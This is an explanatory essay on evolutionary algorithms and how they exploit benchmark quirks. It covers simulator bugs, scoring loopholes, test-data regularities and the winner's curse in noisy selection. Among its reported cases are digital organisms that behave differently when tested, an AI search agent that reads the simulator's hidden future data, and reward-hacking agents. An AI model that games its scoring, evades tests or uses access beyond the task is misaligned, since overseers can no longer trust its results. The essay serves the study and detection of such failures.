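# Why evolutionary algorithms exploit benchmark quirks, and how this produces brittle policies

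## Evolutionary algorithms, policies and the scores that select them

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that scores a population of candidate solutions, keeps the better ones and makes varied copies of them. It repeats this process, and each round is called a generation. The method is modelled on Darwinian evolution. John Holland introduced one branch, the genetic algorithm, in the 1970s, and Ingo Rechenberg named another, the "evolution strategy", in his doctoral thesis. People use these methods when they can measure how good a design is but have no formula whose slope would show them how to improve it. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, mention evolved antennas that NASA flew in space and patentable circuit designs.

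An evolutionary algorithm can reach a high score by solving the problem or by exploiting a flaw in how the experimenter measured success, such as a bug in a simulator. A design that depends on the bug may stop working once somebody fixes it.

*The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter in a draft of the textbook *Neuroevolution* (2025) by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, describes a standard task in which a simulated two-legged walker must cross rough ground within a time limit without falling over. At every time step, the walker's controller receives 24 numbers (ten distance readings from a laser sensor, plus joint angles and foot contacts) and outputs a torque for each of the four motors. The score is mostly the distance covered, minus a small penalty for motor effort.

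The controller is a *policy*, a rule that turns an agent's observations into actions. Here the rule is a small neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. The *benchmark* is everything that produces the score: the simulator, the terrain, the time limit and the scoring formula. *Fitness* is the score that the benchmark returns for a candidate. For simplicity, fitness here is the distance in metres that the walker covers before it falls. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the intuitive measure for a legged robot.

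The *intended task* is what the experimenter wants done, and it is broader than the benchmark. The experimenter wants a controller that can walk over ground like the simulator's, and perhaps later do so in a physical machine. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) explains that researchers mostly evolve robot policies in simulation because real trials are slow and expensive and can wreck the hardware. The field also has no procedure for writing a fitness function that captures everything the designer cares about, so distance travelled in a simulator has to serve as a proxy for walking.

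### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm selects individual candidates and varies them by mutation and, often, recombination. Real policies have thousands or millions of parameters. Give the walker a policy with just three, and let six candidates start from random values. The simulator runs each policy and returns these distances:

| Candidate | Parameters | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
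| A | 0.2, 0.9, −0.4 | 3.1 |
| B | 0.7, 0.1, 0.5 | 7.4 |
| C | −0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 | 8.6 |
| E | 0.9, −0.2, 0.1 | 5.0 |
| F | −0.6, −0.5, 0.2 | 0.4 |

The algorithm then selects parents. Truncation selection keeps the top few candidates (D, B and E) as parents and discards the rest (A, C and F). Gentler schemes include tournament selection, which draws a small random group and takes its fittest member, and roulette-wheel selection, which gives every candidate a chance that grows with its fitness. According to *The Basics*, another chapter of the same textbook, truncation tends to converge quickly and can reduce the population's diversity.

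D, the best of the six, also passes into the next generation unchanged, a practice called elitism. To fill each of the five remaining places, the algorithm picks two of the three parents at random and recombines them. In uniform crossover, each of the child's parameters is equally likely to come from either parent. Mutation then adds a small random number to each parameter. In this example, the number is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1.

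| New candidate | Parents | After crossover | After mutation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, unchanged | – | 0.50, 0.80, 0.30 | 8.6 |
| 2 | D and B | 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.32 | 9.8 |
| 3 | B and E | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.39 | 6.9 |
| 4 | D and E | 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.62, −0.24, 0.16 | 2.7 |
| 5 | D and B | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.47, 0.89, 0.43 | 8.1 |
| 6 | B and E | 0.7, −0.2, 0.5 | 0.71, −0.06, 0.45 | 6.3 |

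These six replace the old population, and the next round starts from their new simulator scores. The mean distance has risen from 4.3 metres to 7.1, and the best from 8.6 to 9.8. Candidate 4 barely walks, although both its parents walked tolerably well, because crossover and mutation make changes whether or not they improve the walk. The next round of selection will remove it.

Evolutionary algorithms change little at full scale. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan et al., 2017) evolved networks with over four million parameters to play Atari video games, using a population of about a thousand, truncation selection, Gaussian mutation and elitism. It omitted crossover for simplicity, and its runs lasted between 348 and 1,834 generations.

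In the walker's first round, the simulator passed only six numbers to the algorithm. Suppose D had covered its 8.6 metres by falling forward and sliding on its chest over ground that the simulator made too slippery. Its fitness would still have been 8.6, and it would have had just as many children.

### The evolution strategy

"Evolution strategy" is an old name for a broad family. The version that matters most for recent work on policies is the one that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, developed at OpenAI. Instead of a population that survives from one generation to the next, it keeps a single parameter vector θ. Each generation it surrounds θ with a cloud of random variants, scores them all, and moves θ towards the ones that did well:

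θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Rₙ εₙ

The symbols are as follows.

- θ is the current parameter vector, the centre of the cloud, and θ_new is the centre for the next generation.
- N is the number of variants, and n counts through them from 1 to N.
- εₙ is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variant n has the parameters θ + σεₙ, where σ is a fixed number that sets how wide the cloud is.
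- Rₙ is the score of variant n, usually after rescaling.
- α is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this form in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* to adjust language models with billions of parameters. They rescaled the scores in each generation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and absorbed the textbook form's extra factor of 1/σ into α.

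An example with one parameter shows how this works. Suppose θ is 0.50, σ is 0.1, and the four values drawn for ε are 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5. The variants are then 0.60, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.45. If they walk 9, 6, 8 and 7 metres, their rescaled scores are 1.34, −1.34, 0.45 and −0.45. Multiplying each score by its own ε and averaging gives 0.78, so with α at 0.1 the centre moves from 0.50 to about 0.58. The bad variants contributed as much to this move as the good ones, because a low score at 0.40 pushes the centre away from 0.40. All four variants are discarded, and the simulator has never run the new centre.

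What does this procedure maximise? Write F(θ) for the fitness of one parameter vector. A genetic algorithm searches for a θ with a high F(θ). The evolution strategy climbs a different function, the average fitness over the whole cloud:

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

where E means the average over random draws of ε. For Gaussian noise the slope of J is (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) · ε], and the sum in the update rule estimates that average from N samples. Salimans and colleagues describe J as a blurred copy of F.

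Averaging over nearby parameter settings matters when a good score depends on exact settings. Suppose one setting takes the walker 12 metres but variants close to it average 4, while another takes it 9 metres and its variants average 8.5. A genetic algorithm that finds both ranks the 12-metre policy first and, with elitism, keeps it. An evolution strategy favours the second region because it compares the averages, 4 and 8.5. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates an extreme case on an artificial landscape, a hill with the fitness at its top set to zero. With a wide cloud of variants (σ = 0.16), the evolution strategy's centre settled in this hole, where fitness was lowest, because most of the cloud then lay on the high ring around it. With a tiny cloud (σ = 0.002), it stayed close to the edge of the hole, much as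 an ordinary gradient method did.

A genetic algorithm exerts some of the same pressure, but indirectly. A parent on a narrow fitness peak has mostly poor children, so its line tends to die out when mutation is heavy and there is no elitism. The evolution strategy favors policies that tolerate changes in their own parameters, but whether those policies also tolerate new terrain is a separate, empirical question.

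### Programs, archives and language models

Genetic programming applies the evolutionary loop to programs. *Quality Diversity Optimization*, a set of EPFL lecture slides, presents John Koza's 1992 version alongside Holland's genetic algorithm. Koza's version represents each candidate program as a tree. A walker's program might multiply the hip angle by 0.7 and add 0.3 if the left foot is touching the ground. The additions and multiplications are branching points, and the sensor readings and constants are leaves. Crossover moves a branch from one parent to another, and mutation replaces a branch with a random one. The resulting program can be short enough for a person to read, which makes it easier to find out how it got a high score.

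Quality-diversity algorithms keep many high-scoring candidates that behave differently. The standard one is Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites. The user first picks a few features of behaviour, such as a walker's step length and the lean of its torso, and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm fills some cells with random candidates. It then picks an occupied cell at random, makes a varied copy of the occupant, scores the copy and measures its features. The copy takes the cell that matches those features if the cell is empty or the copy outscores the current occupant. The result is a grid containing the best walker found for each combination of step length and lean. In *DEI* (2026), the candidates are small programs, called warriors, that fight inside a simulated computer memory, and one of the two features is the share of the memory that a warrior touches. Candidates in MAP-Elites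 compete only with others that behave alike, which protects odd but promising designs, but within each cell the algorithm still keeps whichever candidate scores highest.

LLM-driven evolution uses a large language model to produce variation. A typical system puts the text of one or more high-scoring programs into a prompt, asks the model for an improved version, runs the result and keeps it if the score is good enough. Qiu and colleagues cite four such projects from 2024 and 2025, and treat this use of language models as an established line of research. Selection works as before, but variation changes because the model can draw on what it learned about programming, so a single "mutation" can purposefully rewrite a whole function. If the prompt also describes how the benchmark computes the score, the model can use that information to write the new program, which mutation by Gaussian noise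 cannot do.

### The contrast with reinforcement learning

Gradient-based reinforcement learning is also used on these benchmarks. In policy gradient methods, a large group of such algorithms, the network outputs probabilities for actions, and the walker samples its actions from these probabilities. The method then adjusts the parameters to make actions that preceded high reward more likely. The randomness is usually in the actions, whereas an evolutionary algorithm changes the parameters before a run and keeps them fixed until it ends.

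Reinforcement learning also uses more detailed feedback than evolution does. In a run of a thousand time steps, it can use a thousand rewards, which reflect events such as a few millimetres of progress or a stumble. Because it also uses their timing, it can credit the push-off that came just before a gain. Evolution uses only the total reward from the run. Salimans and colleagues consider this an advantage when rewards are rare or delayed. They calculate that the variance of a simple policy gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the variance of their own estimate does not depend on it. When the benchmark supplies plenty of reward at every step, reinforcement learning often needs fewer trials, according to *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning*, a later chapter of the textbook.

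Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning overlap. An evolution strategy estimates a gradient from the scores it collects, so Such and colleagues class it with the gradient-based methods and reserve "gradient-free" for algorithms like their own. Some reinforcement learning researchers have also added noise to parameters. Neither approach has direct access to the intended task. If a simulator bug adds three metres to the walker's distance, it adds three metres to the reinforcement learner's total reward too.

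### Two claims

The usual complaint about evolution combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that evolutionary algorithms are especially prone to exploits, behaviours whose fitness depends on a feature of the benchmark that is not part of the intended task. Testing this claim requires a comparison with other methods on the same benchmark, and the outcome is uncertain. Selecting on the total score discards information about how a walker earned it, but Qiu and colleagues report that their evolution strategy gamed its reward less than reinforcement learning did.

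The other claim is that exploits make policies brittle, meaning that their performance falls sharply under changes that the intended task allows. Lehman lists two separate safety problems: reward hacking, where evolution maximises fitness in an unexpected and undesirable way, and robustness to distributional shift, which concerns situations that never came up in training. The sliding walker has both problems, since it will stop on gravel. But a walker with an ordinary gait, evolved only on flat ground, may fall on a slope without having exploited anything. An exploit that relies on a feature that never changes can also keep working indefinitely.

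## What counts as a benchmark quirk, and when using one is a failure

The over-slippery ground that let the sliding walker travel 8.6 metres is a *benchmark quirk*, a feature of the benchmark that affects fitness but isn't part of the intended task. A feature counts as a quirk if changing it would alter the fitness of at least some policies but leave the experimenter's task the same. Realistic friction would stop the slider, but the task would still be to walk across the ground. Gravity also affects every walker's fitness, but it is part of the task, because a walker that didn't have to hold itself up would be solving a different problem.

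Policies depend on quirks to varying degrees. If a policy covers 11 metres with a simulator bug and 8 without it, the bug accounts for 3 metres and walking for the rest. Rounding in the simulator's arithmetic contributes slightly to almost every policy's score, so the word "exploit" is useful only when removing the quirk would lower the score enough to matter.

### Overfitting, noise and surprise

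A policy can fail outside its benchmark without exploiting a quirk, for example because it has overfitted. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, evolved programs to control a runway system that stops aircraft by braking a cable. Each program braked 25 simulated aircraft during evolution. Feldt then ran the best program from each of 80 runs on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. The average program failed on 1,299 of them, the best on 392 and the worst on 3,609. Some landings were hard for nearly every program (79 of the 80 programs failed on each of 22 landings), but a program that handles the 25 landings used in its evolution and fails on similar ones has overfitted.

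Strictly speaking, the choice of those 25 landings is also a feature of the benchmark that affects fitness and could change without changing the task. But overfitting to them differs from an exploit because each landing was a fair example of the task, and a larger sample would have left less room for it. An error in the simulator's force calculation is present in every landing the simulator can generate, so a program that relied on the error could pass all 10,000 tests.

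Noise is easier to rule out, because a high score caused by noise seldom recurs when the policy is tested again. A walker that happened to get an easy stretch of random terrain will probably do worse next time, whereas one that exploits a quirk will keep scoring well as long as the quirk remains.

Some strange behaviour is sound. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled physical robots to drive towards a light. In the textbook solution, each light sensor drives the opposite wheel, but many of their robots spun towards the light in loops instead. According to Lehman and colleagues, the spinning robots still worked at motor speeds at which the textbook design failed, coped better with differences between individual machines and got stuck in corners less often.

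### Loopholes in the score

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated block creatures together, and scored the creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to get further.

The simulator modelled the falls correctly, but the scoring formula rewarded them. A rigid pole of height *h* that topples about its foot moves its centre sideways by *h*/2, so over ten seconds it averages *h*/20 metres per second without any muscle movement. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle into a stable low position before timing began. Similar outtakes appear as "bloopers" in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the video Sims put online.

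Closing one loophole can open another. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced a static tower. He then scored the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest, and got creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high and improved the score nearly tenfold.

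One common precaution is to score only the outcome, so that the formula does not favour the designer's preferred method. For example, *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of simulated foraging robots, counts only the time that the robots spend over the food. This precaution has limits, because speed over the ground is also an outcome, and the falling creatures achieved it.

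### Errors in the simulator

Sims's swimmers gained undeserved speed from a different source, numerical errors in the physics simulator. The simulator advanced in short time steps, and Sims first used the Euler method, which assumes that the velocities and forces at the start of a step stay constant until its end. This worked well enough for ordinary movement, but in fast movement the errors accumulated, and some creatures shot through the water by twitching small parts of their bodies.

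A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows where the free energy comes from. Its energy should stay constant. If the weight oscillates at ω radians per second and each step lasts Δt seconds, every Euler step instead multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωΔt)²

When ωΔt is 0.01, a hundred steps add about 1 per cent to the energy. If the oscillation is ten times as fast, the same hundred steps multiply the energy by 2.7. Sims's creatures were more complicated than springs, but they also gained more energy from the error when they twitched rapidly.

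Collision code can also add energy by mistake. In Sims's jumping runs, creatures flew into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own parts together. Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a handful of cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps, the simulator pushed them back up, and the resulting vibration moved the robots along quickly.

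Feldt's braking task is the clearest example. The program set the brake pressure once for every 10 metres of cable, for aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second. It had to stop them within 335 metres without subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 g or the cable to more than 360 kilonewtons. Feldt expected a long search, but almost perfect programs appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs braked with enormous force. The simulator stored the force in a fixed amount of space, and a value too large for that space rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after 99,999. The simulator therefore recorded no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot, and gave a perfect score. Feldt writes in the 1998 paper that it is crucial for the evaluation environment to be free from errors, because it is used to score every program and is a single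 point of failure.

Such errors still turn up in routine work. *EC surprising us again*, a short University of Tsukuba post from March 2026, describes a student who was evolving soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm. The graph of best fitness per generation looked healthy, starting low, climbing and then levelling off. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed a robot using a bug in the physics simulation to fly away.

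### Regularities in the test data

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes. They showed each network a series of objects, some edible and some poisonous, and rewarded or punished it for eating them. Every generation, they randomly changed which objects were poisonous, so that a network could not inherit the answer and had to learn it.

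High-scoring networks evolved that had hardly any connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly by eating an item only if the previous one was poison. This rule works perfectly when the items alternate, but does no better than chance when equal numbers of each appear in random order. Ellefsen and colleagues solved the problem by randomising the order.

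Testing these networks on thousands of further series would have exposed nothing if the items in those series alternated too.

### Recognisable tests

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small self-copying programs, evolve under high mutation rates. To isolate their robustness to harmful mutations, Ofria tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

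Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, so mutants that copied faster outside the test but stopped copying on those inputs could pass. Other fast mutants died, and the ones that passed made up the remaining population.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain computational tasks, and the survivors now performed them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy itself quickly afterwards. This second trick relied on luck in a single measurement, not on recognizing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment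 and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

### Unstated constraints

Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved designs for a system of lenses. Their best design was twice as good as the solutions that an earlier, non-evolutionary method had identified as probably optimal, but it contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. The design met every formal requirement, and light would have passed through the lens as calculated. Nobody had thought to specify a maximum thickness, because any optical engineer would know not to design a lens that thick.

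*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes a recent parallel, in which an LLM-driven search explored programs that generate solar panel designs. The first designs were about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of the panels hung unsupported in mid-air. The researchers added a check that starts from the panels touching the ground, follows shared corners and penalises any structure with panels it can't reach. The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide, with gaps so small that the simulator let light through solid material. This simulator error appeared only after the researchers had added the missing constraint. With both problems fixed, one design captured 88.8 per cent of the energy of an earlier human-designed cube and used 40 per cent less panel.

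The missing rule may also be about what information an agent can use. *RoboPhD* (2026) describes a scheduling benchmark in which an AI search agent read the simulator's record of which machines would be available in the future. The agent scored far better than any legitimate agent, and the researchers redesigned the interface to block access to the simulator's internals.

These kinds overlap. Ofria's constant inputs were also a regularity in the test data. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of similar incidents from across machine learning, uses only two categories, flawed scores and under-constrained environments, and calls the boundary between them fuzzy. In one case, reinforcement learning agents in the game StarCraft II ran out of the area where they had control, and the game's own software took over and fought well. The category depends on where researchers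 make the repair. Here they changed how the area's boundary worked, but Dharna and colleagues say the same behaviour would have gone under flawed scores if they had deducted points for leaving the area.

### Three hard cases

Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on the multiplexer problem. A multiplexer has address inputs and data inputs, and must pass on whichever data input the address selects. The system evolved sets of rules that looked too small to do this. Hodjat's team suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, but when they ran the rules on every possible input, all the answers were correct.

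The explanation was the order in which the software evaluated the rules. Take a multiplexer with one address input and two data inputs. If the first rule covers address 0, the second can say "output the second data input" without checking the address, because the software reaches it only when the address is 1. The rules depend on this feature of the system that scored them, and would fail in software that evaluated them in another order. But every program depends on the language it is written in, so the rules were a valid and economical solution unless somebody intended to use them in other software.

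Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the experimenters expected even the best to take one step too many and be penalized slightly. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at a fixed number. Lehman and colleagues list this among the legitimate surprises. That is correct if the task was to follow that particular trail, but if the task was to follow trails in general, the trail's length was a quirk, and the organism would presumably stop in the wrong place on trails of other lengths.

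A bug can also exist in the system where the policy will be used. In the video game NERO, players train robots that evolve as the game runs. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine to climb vertical walls. The wiggle was not brittle, because it would have kept working in the released game if the developers had left the bug in. It was still a failure by their standards, and they removed the bug because players were supposed to teach robots to walk around walls.

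### Does a quirk depend on what the designer wanted?

Feldt (2002), in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, points out that "failure" has no meaning without a specification to violate, and that the specification may itself be wrong. A fitness function is a specification that a computer can run. Sims's falling creatures satisfied the fitness function he wrote, so anyone who calls them a failure is appealing to something he wanted but had not written down.

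The official requirements for the aircraft system gave the maximum force on an aircraft's hook only for certain combinations of mass and speed, and the evolved programs' failures clustered next to those points. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) asks whether the client wanted the limits as written or would prefer a limit that varied with mass and speed. The clusters are part of the task if the client wanted the limits as written, and come from a quirk otherwise. Inspecting the simulator cannot show which the client wanted.

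Experts also classify similar behaviour differently. When a search required a gait in which a six-legged robot's feet never touched the ground, the robot evolved to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a valid solution. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips, also with its feet off the ground. They call this an exploit and liken it to the elbow-walking robot. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both collections.

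The other answer sets wishes aside and defines a quirk as a feature that raises fitness in the benchmark but is missing from the system where people will use the policy. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* describes the danger this way, as simulator flaws that do not exist in the real world. The definition also covers physical experiments, where a quirk can be real but specific to one laboratory. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved a circuit that was supposed to generate a steady 25-kilohertz signal, and got a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Its score came from a 2-millisecond sample, or 50 cycles, over which the amplified signal looked stable enough.

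This factual definition doesn't require knowing what the designer intended, and it picks out the exploits that will stop working after deployment. But it is too narrow to be the general definition. A tall robot would also topple in a real car park, the 20-metre lens would obey the laws of optics, and the NERO wiggle would have worked in the finished game. People rejected all three because they were not what anyone had asked for. A general definition has to include the designer's purpose, but the designer only needs to say which changes to the benchmark would leave the task the same.

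### Changing one feature

Under either definition, the test is to change the suspected feature, leave the intended task alone and see whether fitness drops. If F′(θ) is a policy's fitness after the change, the loss, F(θ) − F′(θ), is the part of its original score that depended on the feature. The change for the food-and-poison networks is to shuffle the items, and for the radio it is to switch off the nearby computers. With the flying robot in Tsukuba, the student could halve the simulator's time step. A robot that crawls should then cover about the same distance as before. One kept aloft by an integration error should fly less well or not at all, so if the robot flies as well as before, the bug is somewhere else.

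A policy with no suspected exploit should go through the same change for comparison, because scores can change without an exploit. *Panini* (2026), a study of evolved robot designs, traced a discrepancy in its results to the minor version number of the physics simulator. Matching the version reproduced the original result to the last decimal place in all eight runs. Such a shift shows that the results depend on the simulator's default settings, but not that any robot was exploiting them. There is reason to suspect an exploit when one policy's score collapses under the change and an ordinary policy's score barely moves.

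Scoring the old policy again is also a different experiment from running the search again. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a reinforcement learning agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players by about 20 per cent without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues think it unlikely that the agent would have learned to circle on a track without the lagoon, but confirming this would take a new training run. Moving the targets and running the trained agent again would show only whether that agent relied on their positions. A new search can also find another quirk, as it did for Brenner and colleagues when the slivers replaced the floating panels.

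The test is least informative about unstated constraints. Imposing a maximum thickness disqualifies the 20-metre lens, but anyone who knew to impose it already knew what was wrong. Testing for the other kinds of quirk also requires someone to suspect a particular feature first. Feldt became suspicious because the programs were too good too soon, and Hodjat because there were too few rules. The Tsukuba student's fitness graph gave no such hint, and only a video showed that the robot was flying.

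## How selection favours lucky scores and rare exploits

An evolutionary algorithm receives one number per candidate, and that number mixes three things. Write the score from a single run as

f = s + q + ε

- s is skill, the average score that the policy would get with the benchmark's quirks removed.
- q is quirk value, the extra average score that the quirks supply.
- ε is noise, the gap between this run's score and the policy's average. Over many runs it averages zero.

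The walker that covers 11 metres with a simulator bug and 8 without it has a skill of 8 and a quirk value of 3. If a favourable starting position carries it to 11.6 metres in one run, the noise in that run is 0.6. Selection ranks candidates by f alone, so the winner of a large population is usually above average in skill, quirk value and noise.

### The winner's curse

Leave quirks out for now. Suppose that skill and noise vary independently from candidate to candidate, and that both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_s and σ_ε. The best score among n candidates is then, on average,

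κₙ · √(σ_s² + σ_ε²)

where κₙ is the expected largest value in n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

For normal variables, the skill to expect behind a score is the score multiplied by skill's share of the total variance, σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_ε²). The rest is noise, so the best score overstates the winner's skill by an average of

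κₙ · σ_ε² / √(σ_s² + σ_ε²)

Suppose skill and luck each have a standard deviation of 1 across 1,000 candidates. Scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the best is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Skill makes up half the variance, so the winner's expected skill is 2.3 and the other 2.3 is luck. A second run of the same policy should score about 2.3.

Selection still helps, since the winner's expected skill of 2.3 is well above the population average of 0. But the most skilful of the 1,000 candidates has a skill of about 3.2 and has probably lost to a luckier one. With a million candidates, the winner's expected skill and the amount by which its score overstates that skill both rise to 3.4.

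Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the prize is worth. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the formula for candidates whose errors are correlated. They also consider a proposed change that truly lowers performance by one standard deviation of the noise. The algorithm rejects most such changes because they look bad. Among those it accepts, noise has raised the score by an average of 1.53 standard deviations, so they look like improvements of about half a standard deviation.

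The amount of noise can also differ between policies. For example, a hopping robot is more likely to fall than one that uses both legs equally if the wrong leg starts in a high position (Flageat and Cully, 2023, *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*). Suppose fifty steady policies and fifty erratic ones all have the same skill, but their scores have noise with standard deviations of 1 and 3 respectively. The luckiest steady policy should score about 2.2 above its skill, and the luckiest erratic one about 6.7. An algorithm that scores each policy once will therefore tend to pick an erratic one.

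### Overstated scores in recent searches

In Hu and Tang's experiments, small language models revised their own instructions. Each generation, a model wrote four new versions of its current instruction. The algorithm scored them on a fixed set of test items and kept the best if it beat the current one. With 16 test items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

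They found the same problem in GEPA, an evolutionary algorithm that uses a language model to rewrite prompts. With 16 validation items, GEPA measured a gain of 38.8 points on a question-classification task, but the real gain was 19.2. On a set of banking queries, it measured a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2. On school mathematics problems, it measured a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse than the one it started from. The measured gains come from the scores GEPA uses for selection, whereas its developers' published results come from separate test sets.

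Running the same 16 items again would not have exposed the error, because much of the luck came from which items were in the set. The error therefore resembles the overfitting of Feldt's braking programs more than noise that changes with every run. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the search has never used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains.

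McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, encountered ordinary run-to-run noise. The candidates were chains of small language models that write a program, run it and try to repair it. The same chain can produce different code each time, so scoring each chain once inflated the results by 5 to 7 per cent and favoured what McAndrews calls "lucky genomes".

A third result, from Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), is harder to interpret. Metoyer searched for reward formulas that help a reinforcement learner in small grid worlds. One search used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of the cloud from which it samples candidates, and the other drew formulas at random. Each search tried 120 candidates and scored them with three random seeds on each of two tasks. Metoyer then tested the top three from each search with ten fresh seeds per task. The CMA-ES finalists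 all scored lower than before, with the best of them dropping from 0.707 to 0.587, while the random-search finalists all scored higher.

Metoyer suggests a winner's curse, but only as an after-the-fact interpretation, and says the different seeds could also explain the result. The winner's curse cannot explain the whole pattern. Random search also picked its top three from 120 noisy scores, so its finalists' scores should have fallen too.

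### Averaging removes noise but not quirk value

If the algorithm runs each candidate r times and averages the scores, the variance of the noise falls to σ_ε²/r. Skill and quirk value don't change, because both are part of the candidate's average score.

To see the effect, let quirk value also vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, independently of skill. The winner among 1,000 candidates then breaks down like this:

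| Runs per candidate | Best score | Skill | Quirk value | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.61 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 4.70 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 4.60 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.02 |

Averaging makes the winner more skilful, but it also raises the winner's quirk value from 1.87 to 2.29, because it reduces noise that had obscured differences in both. As with the food-and-poison networks, more runs expose a quirk only if the experimenter varies the quirk between runs.

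Averaging also uses up evaluations that could have gone to new candidates. In the earlier case without quirks, with 1,000 runs in total, testing 1,000 candidates once each gives a winner with an expected skill of 2.29. Testing 100 candidates ten times each gives 2.39. Averaging reduces the expected overstatement in the winner's score from 2.29 to 0.24, but the policy is only slightly better.

### How a search finds a rare exploit

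The normal distribution is a poor description of most quirks. Few walkers would gain anything from a bug that launches robots into the air, and those that did would gain a great deal. If a fraction p of candidates hit such an exploit, the probability that at least one of n independent candidates does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an exploit that one candidate in 10,000 hits, this gives:

| Candidates evaluated | Probability of finding the exploit |
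|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

If one policy in 10,000 triggers an exploit, an experimenter who tries out a new benchmark on a hundred policies will almost certainly miss it. The search that follows will almost certainly find it, because it evaluates many more policies. The shortest of Such and colleagues' Atari runs, with 348 generations of about a thousand candidates, would be expected to find the exploit about 35 times.

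An exploit matters only if the candidate that finds it wins. In the population of 1,000 with no other quirks, the best ordinary score is about 4.6. An exploit worth 10 gives a candidate of average skill a score of around 10, so that candidate will almost certainly come first. Even a candidate that can barely walk may well come first with it. An exploit worth 1 would usually not lift a candidate above the ordinary scores.

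Most candidates in a real run are varied copies of earlier winners, so they are not independent draws. This can speed up discovery of an exploit if some of the steps towards it also raise fitness, or prevent discovery if the exploit needs parameters far from anything in the population. The formula describes how chance discoveries accumulate, but p changes as the population moves.

### How elitism keeps an exploit and tournaments spread it

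A single exploiter can still disappear. Suppose an algorithm selects parents from a population of 1,000 by running 1,000 tournaments, each between two randomly drawn candidates. The chance that no tournament includes the exploiter is 14 per cent. Even if one does, mutation may break the exploit in every child. Elitism removes this risk by copying the top scorer unchanged into the next generation, so the exploit has to turn up only once.

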